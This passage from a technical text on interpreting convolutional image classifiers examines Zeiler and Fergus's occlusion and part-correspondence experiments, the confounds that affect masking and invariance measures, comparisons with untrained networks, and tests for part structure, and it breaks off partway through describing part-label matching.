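A positive entry marks a response that the part had been raising, and a negative entry marks one that it had been suppressing. Zeiler and Fergus kept only the signs of the entries and compared every pair of photographs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{\substack{i,j=1\\ i\neq j}}^{5} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\,\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big).$$

The Hamming distance $\mathcal{H}$ counts the entries in which two lists differ. A low score means that covering the part had a consistent effect across the dogs.

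For a small example, take a layer with six responses and three dogs, each with its left eye covered.

| Dog | Original responses | Left eye covered | Difference | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 0, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 4, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 | +, 0, 0, −, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 5, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, −3, 0, 0 | +, 0, 0, −, 0, 0 |
| C | 6, 1, 2, 0, 0, 4 | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 4 | 3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +, 0, +, 0, 0, 0 |

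Dogs A and B have a distance of 0. Their first responses fell by different amounts, 4 and 1, but both changes have the same sign. Dog C differs from each of the others in the third and fourth entries, so those distances are both 2. The average distance is 4/3, and dividing it by the six entries gives a score of 0.22. Suppose that covering random regions changed two entries for each dog, and that no entry changed for more than one dog. Every pair would then differ in four entries, giving a score of 0.67. By this measure, covering the eye has a much more consistent effect than covering a random region.

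Zeiler and Fergus's results are also averages, which they labelled "mean feature sign change". The values are so small that they only make sense as shares of the entries.

| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

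In layer 5, the eyes score well below the random regions, and the spreads don't overlap. The nose also scores lower, but its spread overlaps with that of the random regions between 0.090 and 0.096. In layer 7, the second fully connected layer, the eyes and nose score at most 0.005 below the random regions, a gap far smaller than the spreads. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes "some degree" of correspondence in layer 5. They suggested that it fades in layer 7 because the upper layers may serve to distinguish breeds.

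### Other explanations for the agreement

Five photographs make only ten pairs, and each photograph appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. All five also show dogs. The experiment therefore does not test whether wheels or birds' legs would give the same result, or whether a cat's eye would count as the same part as a dog's.

Position is a more serious problem. In photographs of dogs facing the camera, the left eye tends to be in about the same place. Layer 5 outputs a grid of 6 × 6 positions with 256 units at each, and covering a region mainly affects the grid positions near it. Covering the left eye therefore disturbs about the same positions in every photograph. Covering random regions disturbs different positions, which is enough to make the sign lists differ between photographs. This objection is based on the network's design, not on an experiment.

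To see how large the effect could be, suppose that covering a region disturbs 4 of the 36 grid positions. Each unit at those positions has a 50% chance of changing, and a change is equally likely to be an increase or a decrease. The changes for one dog image are independent of those for another, so there is no correspondence between them.

If two dogs have the same 4 positions disturbed, their signs match at a given entry when neither changes (a chance of 1/4) or when both change in the same direction (1/8). They differ with a chance of 5/8, and the score is

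$$\frac{4 \times 5/8}{36} \approx 0.069.$$

If the disturbed positions are different, 8 positions are involved. At each of them one dog's entries have an even chance of changing while the other's stay at zero, so the score is

$$\frac{8 \times 1/2}{36} \approx 0.111.$$

These values are close to those in the table, but the inputs to the calculation are invented, so the match is not evidence that the network behaved this way. A real mask would also disturb more than four positions, because units in layer 5 have wide windows and taking signs gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one. The calculation shows only that position alone can produce a gap of this size.

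The layer 7 results fit this explanation. Layer 7 has 4,096 units and no spatial grid, so covering regions in different places no longer affects separate blocks of entries. Between layers 5 and 7, the scores for the eyes hardly moved, while the score for random regions fell from 0.107 to 0.073, so the gap closed mainly because random regions became more consistent. If the upper layers were separating the breeds, one would expect the eyes to become less consistent. But scores from different layers are hard to compare, since one layer may have more silent units than another. Fully connected layers can also carry information about position, so losing the grid doesn't entirely remove the influence of position.

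Silent units can also lower the score. A unit that gives zero both before and after the region is covered contributes a zero to the difference vector, and two zeros count as agreement. In the six-entry example, suppose that covering some region changed only one entry in each dog, and a different entry each time. Every pair would differ in two entries and score 0.33, half the score of the random regions, although the dogs have no change in common. A mask with no effect would score 0, the best possible score. The eyes could therefore score lower than the random regions because covering them changed fewer responses, even if the changes did not agree.

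The dogs' eyes also look alike as patterns of pixels. Most are dark discs surrounded by lighter fur, so a grey mask brightens that spot in nearly every photograph. The same mask placed over random regions may brighten one dog's coat and darken another's. Filters with random weights might also respond more consistently to masked eyes than to masked random regions, but Zeiler and Fergus did not repeat the test on an untrained network.

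Two sets of masks would separate the effect of position from the effect of the part. Both would be applied to photographs shifted so that the left eye lies in a different place in each. The first set would cover the eyes wherever they are. If the network encodes left eyes as such, the changes in its responses should still agree across photographs once the analysis allows for the shift, for example by keeping only each unit's largest response anywhere on the grid. The second set would cover the same place in every photograph, so that the mask falls on an eye in one, an ear in another and the background in a third. Any agreement between the changes would then have to come from position.

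Also running both sets on an untrained network would show how much of the agreement came from training. Counting only the entries that changed in both photographs would remove the advantage of masks with weak effects. Later researchers avoided some of these problems by testing correspondence with marked points on many objects.

The five-dog analysis appears in the version of the paper that Zeiler and Fergus posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2013, along with a figure on how the network's responses change when the image is shifted, enlarged or rotated. The main text of the version published at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2014 omits both without explanation. It keeps the grey square, the three photographs and the conclusion about local structure. The conference paper can therefore be cited for the claim that the network is sensitive to local regions, but not for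 the claim that it matches parts across images.

### When either eye is enough

Covering one region at a time can miss a part that the network uses. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when it detects at least one eye and 0.3 when it detects none. Covering either eye alone leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other eye is still visible. The resulting occlusion map shows both eyes as irrelevant, although covering both would lower the probability to 0.3.

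Now suppose a second network needs both eyes to be visible, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 if one or both are covered. Covering either eye alone lowers the probability by 0.6, so the two scores add up to 1.2, twice the loss from covering both.

| What the network needs | Covering the left eye | Covering the right eye | Covering both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one eye | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
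| Both eyes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the terms of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, occlusion measures only what a patch adds when everything else is present. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages what the patch adds across all combinations of the other patches. With two eyes, the left eye can be covered first or second. In the first network, covering it lowers the output by 0 if it is covered first and by 0.6 if it is covered second, an average of 0.3. In the second network, the drops are 0.6 and 0, which also average 0.3. The Shapley value correctly assigns each eye half of the total, but it doesn't distinguish the two networks. Measuring every combination does, but it takes many more runs, 1,024 for ten regions.

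Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's photographs with the average colour and trained new copies of ResNet-50 on the result. The new networks still classified 63.53% of the damaged test images correctly, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on clean images. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble one another, so the remaining pixels still contained much of the information in the missing ones.

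A flat spot on an occlusion map is poor evidence that the network ignores the part underneath. When one eye is covered, for example, the other eye, the muzzle or the texture of the coat may be enough to identify the animal. Networks can also differ in how well they recognise partly hidden objects, which is a separate question from which parts they rely on.

### What the mask adds to the picture

Covering a dog's eye hides the eye but also adds a sharp-edged grey square, which ordinary photographs of dogs rarely contain. The probability of "dog" may fall because the eye is hidden or because the square is there.

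Hooker and colleagues showed that the second effect can be large. When they tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the images with 90% of the pixels replaced, without retraining it, its accuracy was 0.5%. A retrained network got 63.53% of those images right, so most of the drop need not have come from lost information. They found the same effect in artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried any information. When they removed the 12 useless inputs first, a model they had not retrained quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone.

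As Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, retraining produces a different network from the one researchers set out to explain. The new network may rely on scattered pixels that the original never used, so the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% cannot be attributed entirely to the artefact. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the retraining benchmark has a persistent bias related to how blurred the importance maps are.

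Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, examined the wrong answers ResNet-50 gave as they blacked out more and more 16 × 16 pixel squares of ImageNet photographs. The network began to label the pictures "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares they blacked out. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the network's answers were largely unrelated to what was still visible. Its answers also changed quickly when they blacked out the least important squares first. They called this distortion missingness bias.

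Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when they replaced the black squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise. They found it in Inception v3 and VGG-16 as well as ResNet-50. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and a blurred region can still reveal what it contains. Training the network on pictures with half of their squares missing also reduced the bias.

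Jain and colleagues also tested how such a distortion affects an explanation of the network's answer. LIME, a popular method, hides many random sets of regions and fits a simple model to estimate how much each region contributes. They ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different mask colours and compared the regions it ranked as most important. The results for any two colours agreed little more than random choices would. This makes redundant parts hard to study, because hiding many regions at once can reveal that either eye is enough, but it also produces the pictures that networks handle worst.

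Zeiler and Fergus's single square is a milder intervention than dozens of black tiles, since the bias was weaker for very large patches and one square doesn't look like a crossword. Missingness bias is also a poor explanation for the error in their first photograph, because the wrong answer, "tennis ball", names something in the picture, so the network was still using the visible parts of the image. The bias is a bigger problem for small differences in probability and for the five-dog analysis, where even a slight change in a response counts. The random masks in that analysis also have edges, so they control for part of the problem, but the contrast at those edges depends on the surrounding image.

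In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that the border of a covered square can produce a line of strong responses after one block of layers in ResNet-50. They attributed this to filters that detect edges. They also found that the shape of a mask can reveal what it hides. When they covered a pair of sunglasses exactly, the network could often still name them because the hole was shaped like sunglasses. To measure this effect, they cut the mask into quarters and swapped them around, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed its outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with the intact outline was higher than expected if the network ignored the outline. An ear-shaped mask could similarly make an ear seem unimportant, because the network could still use the ear's outline.

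The colour of the mask can also cause the opposite error. With black masks, the network often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse", so the experimenter would underestimate how well the network could identify the bird from the rest of the picture.

Layer masking keeps the covered region out of the network's calculation. At every layer, it fills a thin strip inside the border of the hole with averages of the neighbouring values, so that there is no sharp edge for the filters to detect, and then discards the outputs that depend only on the hole. In tests of ResNet-50, more and more of each photograph was covered, and accuracy was averaged over the whole process. With randomly chosen 16 × 16 squares, the average was 0.181 for black masks, 0.240 for grey masks and 0.577 for layer masking. The results were much closer with irregular segments that followed the contents of the picture, at 0.395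 for black masks, 0.463 for grey masks and 0.551 for layer masking.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that grey squares reduced accuracy more when placed at random than when placed over the most important parts of the image first (0.240 against 0.374). If accuracy depended only on what was hidden, covering the most important parts first should have reduced it more. They attributed the result to the layout of the grey squares, which tend to lie together when they cover important parts but look like a maze when scattered at random.

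Another approach is to fill the covered patch with something plausible. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, using a generative model trained on healthy samples to paint over tumours. The weakness, as Balasubramanian and Feizi pointed out, is that a model filling in a dog's missing snout may well paint another snout. Prediction Difference Analysis, an older method, averages the network's output over likely contents of the patch. This avoids some unnatural pictures, but if the rest of the face makes an eye almost certain, nearly all the likely contents will be eyes.

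More recent work attempts to correct the network's output rather than the masks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a classifier that labelled brain scans "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. They fitted a linear correction to the classifier's outputs to make those for masked scans match those for the originals as closely as possible. This reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining. Their image classifier was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so the result may not carry over to convolutional networks. Correcting the output would also not change measurements taken inside the network, such as Zeiler and Fergus's layer 5 signs.

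Experimenters can also avoid masks by generating the pictures from scratch. *FunnyBirds* (2023) is a set of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. An experimenter can have the program draw a bird without its beak, which avoids the grey square or beak-shaped hole that a mask would leave. The designers also made sure that removing a part never turns one species into another. However, a network trained on these drawings may have learned to pick out their five distinct parts much more easily than a network trained on photographs would.

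## Transforming the image and comparing layers

Covering a dog's eye removes information from the photograph. An experimenter can instead shift, resize or rotate the whole picture and measure how much each layer's responses change. Even if a unit keeps responding to a dog's face after such a change, the network may not have learned what a face is or how its parts fit together. Zeiler and Fergus included a test of this kind in their 2013 study, and later researchers have measured invariance and equivariance more carefully.

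### Five shifted, scaled and rotated photographs

Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs and shifted them vertically, changed their size and rotated them by varying amounts. They compared each altered photograph with the original using the Euclidean distance

$$d_l(g)=\lVert f_l(gx)-f_l(x)\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $g$ the transformation and $f_l(x)$ the list of responses in layer $l$. To calculate it, one subtracts the two lists entry by entry, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. They plotted this distance for layers 1 and 7, along with the probability that the network gave to the correct label.

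In layer 1, even small transformations changed the responses drastically. In layer 7 they had less effect, and the distance between the responses to the original and transformed images grew almost in proportion to the size of the shift or scaling. The probability of the correct label was stable under shifting and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects that look similar when rotated, such as an entertainment centre (furniture for a television).

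The training procedure helps to explain this pattern. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 224-pixel squares cut from the corners and centre of each 256-pixel image, and on mirror images of those squares. The same dog therefore appeared in positions up to 32 pixels apart with the same label. They did not add rotated copies. Ordinary photographs also show dogs at many sizes, but rarely upside down.

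A network's label can stay stable even if the units below the classifier are not invariant, because the classifier can learn to assign the same label to several different sets of responses, just as it labels both a face and a side view "pomeranian". The probability curves therefore describe the behaviour of the whole network, and only the distance curves describe its layers.

### Why the curves are hard to compare

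The large distances in layer 1 don't necessarily mean that its responses are fragile, because a layer whose responses shift exactly with the pattern would produce them too. Suppose one row of a unit's map is 0, 0, 5, 0, 0. After the picture shifts by one cell, the row is 0, 0, 0, 5, 0. The unit responds to the same pattern one cell further along, but two entries have changed by 5, so the distance is $\sqrt{25+25}\approx 7.1$. Shifting the picture by another cell leaves the distance at 7.1. The curve therefore rises steeply and then flattens, even though the layer has lost no information about the pattern.

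The distance also depends on how many responses a layer has. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, layer 1 has 96 maps of 55 × 55 positions after pooling, or 290,400 responses, while layer 7 has 4,096. If every response changed by 0.1, the distance would be about 54 in layer 1 and 6.4 in layer 7. Layers can also differ in the typical strength of their responses. One way to correct for both differences is to divide each distance by the average distance between two unrelated photographs in the same layer. A value of 0.5 would then mean that the shift changed the responses half as much as swapping the photograph for an unrelated one.

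Another difficulty is that pooling provides some invariance before any training. For example, a network might pool a row of four responses in pairs, keeping the larger of each pair. If the row is 9, 0, 0, 0, the pooled row is 9, 0. Moving the 9 one place to the right leaves the pooled row unchanged, but moving it one more place changes the pooled row to 0, 9. The measured invariance therefore depends on where the pattern started.

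When a filter moves across an image in large steps, shifting the image by one pixel can change a layer's output more than shifting it by several. Suppose a filter moves in steps of 4 pixels and responds to a thin line only when it lies exactly over it. If the line is at pixel 4, the filter responds. If the image shifts by one pixel, the line falls between two filter positions and the response disappears. If the image shifts by 4 pixels instead, the response returns, one cell along in the layer's output. Real filters respond more gradually, so a one-pixel shift usually weakens the response rather than removing it. A curve that samples only a few large shifts may miss these changes.

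The most basic problem is that a unit with constant output is invariant to everything, so it would come first in any ranking of units by how little they change.

### Rewarding selectivity as well as tolerance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, had already proposed a score that avoids this problem. They count a unit as "firing" when its response exceeds a threshold, and set each unit's threshold so that it fires on about 1% of random inputs. The share of random inputs on which it fires is its global firing rate, $G$. They then collect the inputs that excite the unit most and make a set of altered versions of each one, such as all rotations of less than 15 degrees. The share of these on which the unit fires is its local firing rate, $L$. The score is

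$$S=\frac{L}{G}.$$

A unit with a constant output fires on either all inputs or none, so it cannot fire on exactly 1% of them. The rule is then to choose a threshold that keeps the global rate above 1%, so the unit fires on every input and scores 1. A unit that reaches the 1% target can score at most 1/0.01, or 100. The rates in this table are invented.

| Unit | Global rate | Local rate | Score |
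|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Eye detector that fails after a slight rotation | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Eye detector that tolerates most rotations | 1% | 90% | 90 |
| Grass detector | 1% | 100% | 100 |

The score separates the constant unit from the useful ones, but it ranks the grass detector above both eye detectors. A texture unit easily keeps firing when the image is rotated or shifted because its window still contains grass, but an eye can move out of an eye detector's window.

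Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to two kinds of network that had learned from outdoor photographs without labels. One kind, a stacked autoencoder, learns to reproduce its input and has no built-in tolerance to shifts. They trained 100 copies of the best version at each depth from one to three layers. Invariance rose modestly with depth, but far too consistently for the rise to be due to chance. The deeper networks were slightly less tolerant of shifts and more tolerant of rotation.

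The other network, a convolutional deep belief network, has sliding filters and a form of max pooling. For natural images, the researchers used video filmed at 60 frames per second and treated the same patch up to five frames earlier or later as its altered versions. From the first layer to the second, the score rose from 15.2 to 23.0 for shifts and from 10.7 to 19.3 for objects turning in depth. With simple striped patterns, the score for shifts rose from 68.7 to 95.3. The researchers noted that such gains should be expected because the network was designed to tolerate shifts. The two kinds of network are not directly comparable, because their units respond to areas of different sizes.

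To compare autoencoder layers at different depths, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the best-scoring 20% of units. They explained that a network might use some units for an object's identity and others for its position or orientation, and that averaging over all units would lower the network's score for this useful specialisation. This also applies to parts, because the response of a unit that encodes the nose's position has to change when the nose moves.

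### Finding the rule that undoes a transformation

A change in responses is less of a problem if it follows a simple rule. Lenc and Vedaldi looked for such rules, written $M_g$ in their definition of equivariance, in AlexNet. They inserted an extra layer into the trained network at the point they wanted to study. The layer moves each response to the position that the transformation implies, then mixes the units with a bank of linear filters. They trained only this layer, so that the rest of the network would classify transformed photographs as well as possible.

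AlexNet's top answer was wrong for 43% of the original validation images. Rotating the photographs by 90 degrees without any correction raised the error to 75%. A correction after the first convolutional layer reduced it to 44%, and one after the fifth reduced it to 53%. Turning the photographs upside down also raised the error to 75%, and corrections after the same layers reduced it to 43% and 51% respectively. Layer 1 therefore still contains the information about a rotated photograph, in a form that a simple rule can correct. This supports a different reading of Zeiler and Fergus's steep curve, since responses that change a great deal can still change predictably.

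Lenc and Vedaldi also counted how many units were approximately invariant. Such a unit's response to a transformed image is best predicted from its own response to the original image, rather than from other units' responses. They replaced the learned rules for these units with a simple copy, making as many replacements as they could without worsening classification by more than 5% in relative terms.

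| Layer | Mirrored left to right | Turned upside down | Shrunk to half the area | Rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 55% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 89% | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 18% | 98% | 22% |

Layer 2 has less invariance than layer 1 for all four transformations, so invariance does not simply increase from layer to layer. In layer 5, 255 of the 256 units were invariant to mirroring, but only 47 were invariant to turning the picture upside down. Sliding square filters do not favour left-right mirroring over up-down mirroring, so the difference must come largely from the training images. This is unusually good evidence of learning, because each transformation is a control for the other within the same network.

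The map of an "invariant" unit in this table still shows where a feature is. The inserted layer moves the responses to their mirrored places before the comparison, so a unit that responds to a dog's head on the left of one picture and on the right of its mirror image counts as invariant. Such units are compatible with a code for the arrangement of parts, even though a plain distance between the two maps would be large.

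In another experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi used layer 5 responses to estimate how far cats' heads were rotated, applying rules they had learned from images without cats. They took the true angle from the line between the nose and the midpoint of the eyes. For randomly rotated pictures, the average error was 17.4 degrees, compared with 86.9 degrees for a constant guess. Layer 5 thus preserves information about a head's orientation, but this information need not come from the eyes and nose, because the outline and ears turn with them.

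*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the method handles only affine transformations, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale, needs a separate round of optimisation, and gives results that are hard to interpret. From layer 3 upwards, rules that Lenc and Vedaldi trained to restore the classification did so better than rules trained to reproduce the responses, but they reproduced the responses less accurately. A successful correction therefore shows only that the layer retains what the classifier needs, which may be less than everything it held before. A more recent approach, in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), is based on information theory.

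### Separating viewpoint from the object's shape

When a camera moves from the front of a chair to the side, different surfaces come into view and the legs overlap differently. Flipping or rotating a photograph does not show these changes. Aubry and Russell, in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, studied them with 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. They could render 1,261 chairs from the same 36 angles, which would be hard to do with real photographs.

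Their method splits the responses into a component for the viewpoint, a component for the particular model (its "style") and a remainder. For viewpoint $v$ and style $s$, with the overall average subtracted,

$$F(v,s)=F_{\text{view}}(v)+F_{\text{style}}(s)+\Delta(v,s).$$

The viewpoint component is the average response over all chairs at each angle, and the style component is the average over all angles for each chair. The variances of these two components and the residual add up to the total variance, so each can be expressed as a percentage of it.

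Suppose a unit's response to chair A is 4 from the front and 2 from the side, and its response to chair B is 8 from the front and 6 from the side. The overall average is 5. The front views average 6 and the side views 4, so viewpoint shifts the response by 1 in either direction, which gives a variance of 1. Chair A averages 3 and chair B averages 7, so style shifts it by 2, which gives a variance of 4. Together these make up the total variance of 5, with viewpoint accounting for 20% and style for 80%.

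Aubry and Russell did the same for changes of position and size, and averaged these results with those for rotation to give a single "viewpoint" figure. The average shares for AlexNet across the five kinds of object were as follows.

| Share of the variance | Last pooling layer | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Remainder | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

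Because the shares are relative, a layer's size and how strongly it responds no longer affect the comparison. The pattern also held for a version of VGG and for a network trained to recognise scenes. The trend was weaker with real photographs of 80 objects on a turntable, where the share for rotation fell only from 35.4% to 29.5%.

The viewpoint component's share could fall only because the style component grew. Aubry and Russell also ran a test that avoids this problem. They matched each of 1,000 photographs of chairs to the rendered chair with the most similar responses and checked whether the two faced the same way. The orientations were within 20 degrees of each other for 60% of the photographs with the last pooling layer, 39% with layer 6 and 26% with layer 7. Random guesses would succeed about 11% of the time if all orientations were equally common, so layer 7 probably keeps some information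 about orientation.

Chairs of different styles have different legs, arms and backs, so we would expect the growing share for style if the upper layers described an object's parts in more detail. We would also expect it if they described the object's overall outline. The method cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not vary one part while holding the others fixed.

Position and pose can even become easier to read at higher levels. In monkeys, responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, represent an object's position, size and pose more explicitly than responses in earlier areas do. A hierarchical network model trained to recognise object categories shows the same pattern. This is consistent with the falling share of variance for viewpoint, because a small share can still be easy to read if it is well separated from the rest. Early layers also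 record the position of every edge in the picture, including those in the background, so locating the object first requires working out which edges belong to it.

### Networks with random weights

Neither the fall in sensitivity to viewpoint nor the rise in invariance scores was compared with measurements of the same layers before training. Two studies of untrained versions of AlexNet show why this comparison matters.

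Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each position in each map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in layer 5. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. At their significance level of 0.1%, about 43 units would pass by chance if the image categories made no difference. The units also responded more strongly to several new sets of faces, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result.

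Such units were almost absent from layers 1 and 2 and made up about 0.5% to 0.6% of the units in layers 3 to 5. They kept their preference over a fairly wide range of positions, sizes and rotations, and responded less to upside-down faces. They responded no more to scrambled faces than to non-face objects. The network had not been trained, so these response patterns do not by themselves show that a network has learned the arrangement of a face.

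Baek and colleagues suggest that this happens because faces are simple patterns. They tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for only 39. Classes whose images formed tighter clusters in the layer's responses tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.585. Random filters may therefore pick up a light oval with dark spots far more readily than a bicycle. Zeiler and Fergus based their claim about eyes and noses on dog faces, which may also be simple patterns, so a test on dog faces particularly needs a comparison with an untrained network.

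Training still changed the face units. After Baek and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet with their face images added, it had fewer face units, but the remaining ones were more selective and supported better face detection. Training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no label for them, made the units less selective, as did training on a version with few recognisable faces. A face-selective unit in a trained network is therefore not necessarily left over from the random starting weights. Measuring how much training contributed requires testing the same layer before and after training.

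Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, asked whether such units also tolerate a change of viewpoint. They rendered 3D models of nine kinds of object from different angles and found that layer 5 of untrained AlexNets had an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The toilet units kept their preference over a range of about 105 degrees, wider than the range over which the images were similar pixel by pixel.

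To compare layers, Cheon and colleagues measured each selective unit's invariance as 1 divided by the standard deviation of its average responses at different angles. This measure rose from layer 3 to layer 4 and again from layer 4 to layer 5, so invariance can increase with depth without training. They traced the increase to the random connections, since some layer 5 units happened to receive similar input from layer 4 units that preferred different angles. A unit that adds up the responses of units preferring the front, left and right views will respond to all three.

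The index has some of the weaknesses of the raw distance. If a unit's responses all become half as strong, its index doubles. A unit with constant responses would have an infinite index, although choosing only object-selective units excludes this case. The researchers also called a unit viewpoint-invariant when its responses did not differ significantly between angles, but a statistical test with few images can miss a real difference.

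*Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how networks recognise faces and expressions, took responses from an untrained network and trained only a new output layer on two views of each face. It reports that the network correctly named 16% to 17% of expressions in a third view, close to chance, and 6% to 14% of identities. Random features that are enough to tell faces from chairs may be of little use for telling one face from another across viewpoints.

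Of the layer comparisons, the difference between left-right and up-down mirroring in Lenc and Vedaldi's table is the hardest to attribute to random weights, because nothing about random filters would favour one over the other. The viewpoint results are easier to explain, at least in part, without training, because Cheon and colleagues found the same trend in random networks.

### Different images with the same responses

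In all these tests, a person first chooses a transformation. One can also start from the responses and look for very different images that produce them. *MAME*, which explores such images with the help of human viewers, defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system, whether a person or a network, processes as equivalent.

To make a metamer for a layer, one can record the layer's responses to a photograph of a dog, then adjust the pixels of a noise image until the responses match. If the layer encodes a dog much as people see it, the result should look like a dog. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that people often could not recognise images that a network treated as equivalent to a natural one. The network was thus invariant to changes that make an object unrecognisable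 to people.

This is a problem for inferring human-like parts from invariance. Suppose a metamer contains no visible eye or nose but produces the same layer 5 responses as the photograph of the dog. Later layers will process those responses in the same way for both images. An image therefore doesn't need an eye that people can see to produce whatever layer 5 encodes about the eye.

Metamers do not rule out part detectors for ordinary photographs. A unit might respond to every eye in ImageNet and to no other natural pattern, yet also respond to an artificial texture that no camera would record. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images take largely different paths through a network from photographs, which is a reason for caution here too. But the metamers do show that a network can share people's tolerance to shifts and changes of scale while also having invariances that people lack.

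### Why invariance does not establish parts

The upper layers respond similarly to a dog's face in different positions, even though the pixels are very different. This doesn't show that they have learned the parts of a dog's face, because a much simpler code would also pass the invariance test.

Consider a layer that adds up each unit's responses over the whole image:

$$h_k(x)=\sum_{u,v} f_k(x)[u,v].$$

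Here $f_k(x)[u,v]$ is the response of unit $k$ at position $(u,v)$. If one unit responds to fur and another to grass, this layer records how much fur and grass the picture contains. Shifting the picture by a whole number of cells leaves the sums unchanged, apart from effects at the borders. The layer is therefore almost perfectly invariant to shifts, but it contains no information about how the parts of a face are arranged, and may contain none about eyes or noses.

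A layer can encode how parts are arranged and still fail the invariance test. Suppose a layer records that a dog's left eye is at pixel (60, 80) and its nose at (75, 110), counting from the top left corner. After the picture shifts 16 pixels to the right, the layer records (76, 80) and (91, 110). Both positions have changed, so the layer is not invariant. But it still encodes the arrangement, because the nose's position relative to the eye is (15, 30) in both cases, and a later layer could easily calculate this.

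A layer that recorded only this difference would pass the invariance test, which moves the whole picture, and so would the fur counter. Moving only the nose can distinguish them.

| What the layer records | Shift the whole picture | Move only the nose |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of each texture | No change | No change |
| Position of each part | Changes | Changes |
| Position of the nose relative to the eye | No change | Changes |

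So invariance to whole-image shifts is neither necessary nor sufficient for part structure. The same holds for scaling and rotation, which also move all the parts together. Turning a real object in depth changes the relative positions of its parts in the image, but it also changes many other things.

To test for structure, an experimenter could move only the nose and compare the effect with that of moving an arbitrary patch of the face the same distance. The experimenter could then move the eyes by the same amount as the nose. If a response depends on the nose's position relative to the eyes, it should change when the nose moves and recover when the eyes are moved to match. A response that depends on the nose's absolute position would not recover. To test for correspondence, the experimenter could replace one dog's nose with another's in the same place. If a layer encodes noses alike, its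 response should change little.

Editing a photograph in this way leaves gaps and seams, which could affect the responses as much as a grey mask does. Rendered objects avoid this, and they would also allow a version of Aubry and Russell's analysis with the positions of two parts as the factors. Suppose the eye and the nose can each be on the left or the right of the face, and a unit's response is 10 when both are on the same side and 0 otherwise. The average response is 5 overall, and also 5 for either position of the eye and either position of the nose, so neither factor explains any of the variance by itself and the remainder accounts for all of it.

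A large remainder is a nuisance when separating viewpoint from style, but here it would suggest that a response depends on how two parts are positioned relative to each other. It would not prove this, because a large remainder could also arise if one part hides some of the other, or if a unit whose window covers both parts reacts to an accidental pattern they form together. Running the same analysis on an untrained network and on pairs of arbitrary patches would show how much of the remainder needs a different explanation.

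## Matching units to labelled parts

To test whether a unit detects wheels, a researcher needs to know where the wheels are, both in photographs that activate the unit and in photographs that don't. Part labels provide these locations. If people outline every wheel in thousands of photographs, a program can count how often the unit's responses fall on wheels and how often they fall elsewhere.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made such a count with PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined object parts. The researchers merged closely related labels, so that a car's front-left and back-left wheels both became "car wheel", and dropped parts that were very small or rare. This left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object.

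### Turning units into part detectors

A unit produces a coarse map of numbers, whereas a part label gives an exact region. To compare them, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues drew a box around each labelled part and converted the unit's responses into boxes too.

1. They cropped each photograph to the labelled box around the object, with a little background, and resized the crop to a fixed size. For cow heads, they used only crops of cows.
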